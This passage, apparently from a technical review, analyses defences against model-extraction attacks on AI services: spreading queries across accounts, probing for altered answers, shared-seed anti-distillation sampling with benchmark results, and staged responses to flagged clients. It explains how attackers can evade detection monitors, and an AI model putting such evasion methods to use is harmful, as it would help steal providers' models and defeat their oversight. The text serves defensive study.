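An attacker can also spread the queries across many accounts. If each account could send a full window of 16 queries before the alarm, 50,000 queries would take 3,125 accounts. The real number would be higher, because the score rises while the window is still filling with attack queries. Even so, the campaigns that Anthropic reported used about 24,000 accounts.

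An attacker can easily detect that a provider is returning wrong answers. Sending ten pictures with known labels will show whether the answers are random. If the provider draws a new random label each time, sending one picture twice will usually give two different answers on a ten-class model. The provider could avoid the mismatch by always giving the same wrong label for the same picture, but the pictures with known labels would still reveal the wrong answers.

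### Changing the randomness of a language model's answers

A newer approach for language models alters every account's answers in a way that no single account can notice. A language model writes an answer by drawing one word after another at random from its predicted probabilities, using random numbers generated from a seed. In *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026), the provider controls the seed and leaves the probabilities unchanged.

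The provider sorts queries into private buckets by meaning and counts how many queries in each bucket came from each account. The bucket and the count together determine the seed. An account's first and second algebra questions use different seeds, so its answers are as varied as before. But every account's first algebra question uses the same seed, so an attacker who sends rewordings of one question through ten accounts gets ten similar solutions instead of ten different ones.

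A copy learns less from similar answers. The gap between a model's performance on its training data and on new data shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of independent examples. In the simplest case, where the model generates without prompts, 50 accounts that make 20,000 requests each would normally collect a million independent examples. With shared seeds, they collect only 20,000 distinct examples, so the bound on the gap is about 7 (√50) times larger.

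To test this on real tasks, Diao and colleagues had a large model, Qwen3.5, answer ten versions of each maths or coding question, then trained smaller models on the answers. Versions in the same bucket shared a seed 70% of the time, to allow for sorting mistakes. The table gives the smaller models' scores in percent.

| Test | Model trained on the answers | Before training | After ordinary answers | After answers with shared seeds | Share of the gain that remained |
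|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | Llama-3.1-8B | 43.6 | 73.4 | 62.7 | 64% |
| School maths (GSM8K) | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 23.7 | 73.2 | 60.1 | 74% |
| Competition maths (MATH) | Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5 | 28.2 | 22.5 | 61% |
| Competition maths (MATH) | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 6.2 | 32.7 | 27.6 | 81% |
| Coding (HumanEval) | Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7 | 72.0 | 65.2 | 56% |

The attacker still kept more than half of the gain in every test. The method also depends on sorting queries accurately. In a test on image generators with 50 accounts, the provider mixed shared and independent noise and put some queries in a random bucket. With 70% shared noise and 70% of queries sorted correctly, the copy's images were almost as good as without the defence (an error score of 9.20 against 8.50, where lower is better). When both were 90%, the score rose to 21.09.

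The experiment favours the defence by giving the attacker ten versions of every question. An attacker who sent each question once, with little overlap between questions, would share few seeds and probably lose much less. Diao and colleagues acknowledge that the effect weakens as an attack covers more subjects. An attacker could also send all ten versions through the same account, where every answer uses a new seed. A monitor that counts near-duplicates might catch that account, so the two defences would work better together.

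Nobody has to flag a client, so there are no false alarms. But the method is "lossless" only within each account. If 30 students ask for an essay on the same book from new accounts, they may all receive much the same essay. Someone who knew the exact wording of another customer's question, and how many similar questions came before it, could perhaps reproduce that customer's answer. Diao and colleagues recognise a milder version of this problem for researchers who test a model from many accounts, and recommend giving them separate access without shared seeds.

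### Choosing a response

| Response | What it does to an attacker | What it does to an honest client flagged by mistake | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking | Ends the account's access, but earlier answers remain | Ends the service, visibly | When the alarm goes off |
| Puzzles | Adds hours or days of computing, but almost nothing for attackers with suitable images | Delays correct answers | The client's approximate score |
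| Noise (B4B) | Makes copies of encoders much worse | Makes results worse without notice | The client's approximate coverage, if the noise is new each time |
| Random labels (D-ADD) | Makes copies close to useless, except for attackers with suitable images | Gives wrong answers without notice | That the client is under suspicion, after a few checks |
| Shared seeds | Removes 19% to 44% of the copy's gain | No flagging, but answers may match other customers' | Nothing about a detector |

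Giving a flagged client wrong answers damages a copied model more than any other response, but it also does the most harm if the client is honest. A hospital blocked by mistake can call the provider or switch to another model, while one that receives random diagnoses may act on them and has no reason to complain until something goes wrong.

Average accuracy can hide large losses for a few honest clients. On digits, D-ADD lowered the victim model's accuracy by 0.28 points. That could mean a few scattered errors for everyone, or it could mean that about one account in 320 received only random labels, which are right 10% of the time, while the others lost nothing. Since D-ADD analyzes each account's recent queries together, its errors may well be concentrated in a few accounts. An evaluation should report the accuracy of the worst-served honest clients.

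The main reason to mislead a client with altered answers instead of blocking the account is that the client may not realize it has been flagged. That reason is weak if a few test queries reveal the changes. A provider could announce in its terms that suspicious accounts may receive altered answers, which would be fairer, but attackers would then know to check.

A provider can respond in steps as evidence builds up, so that no decision rests entirely on one uncertain alarm. In the weekly example from the previous section, if one account in 2,000 belongs to an attacker, an account with a likelihood ratio of 100 has only about a 5% chance of being an attacker's. The chance reaches 50% at a ratio of 2,000 and 95% at about 40,000. If an attacker's weeks are unusual half of the time, the ratio takes about 9, 15 and 21 weeks on average to reach these three levels.

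If a flagged client has a 5% chance of being an attacker, a provider could reasonably slow the account down or withhold the model's output probabilities. These measures leave the labels correct, which matters because 19 out of 20 affected clients would be honest. At 50%, a person could review the account. The reviewer can look at payment details and ask what the queries are for, which would quickly clear most customers who run benchmarks. Waiting until this stage also leaves far fewer accounts to review. Blocking could wait until the evidence is stronger or a reviewer has reached a decision, and the customer should be able to appeal.

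Waiting is risky because many attackers will finish within 21 weeks. The early measures therefore have to slow extraction enough to matter, and the puzzles tested so far probably don't. A strict weekly query limit would slow it more, but would also delay honest customers with a backlog. Human review can compromise privacy because staff may have to read queries that contain medical or business secrets. Attackers can also lie to reviewers.

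Even when a reviewer is certain that a client is extracting the model, wrong answers sent to that client can reach innocent people. The client may be a relay that forwards requests from its own customers, who may not know where the answers come from. Blocking the relay's accounts would interrupt their service, while random or poisoned answers would mislead them.
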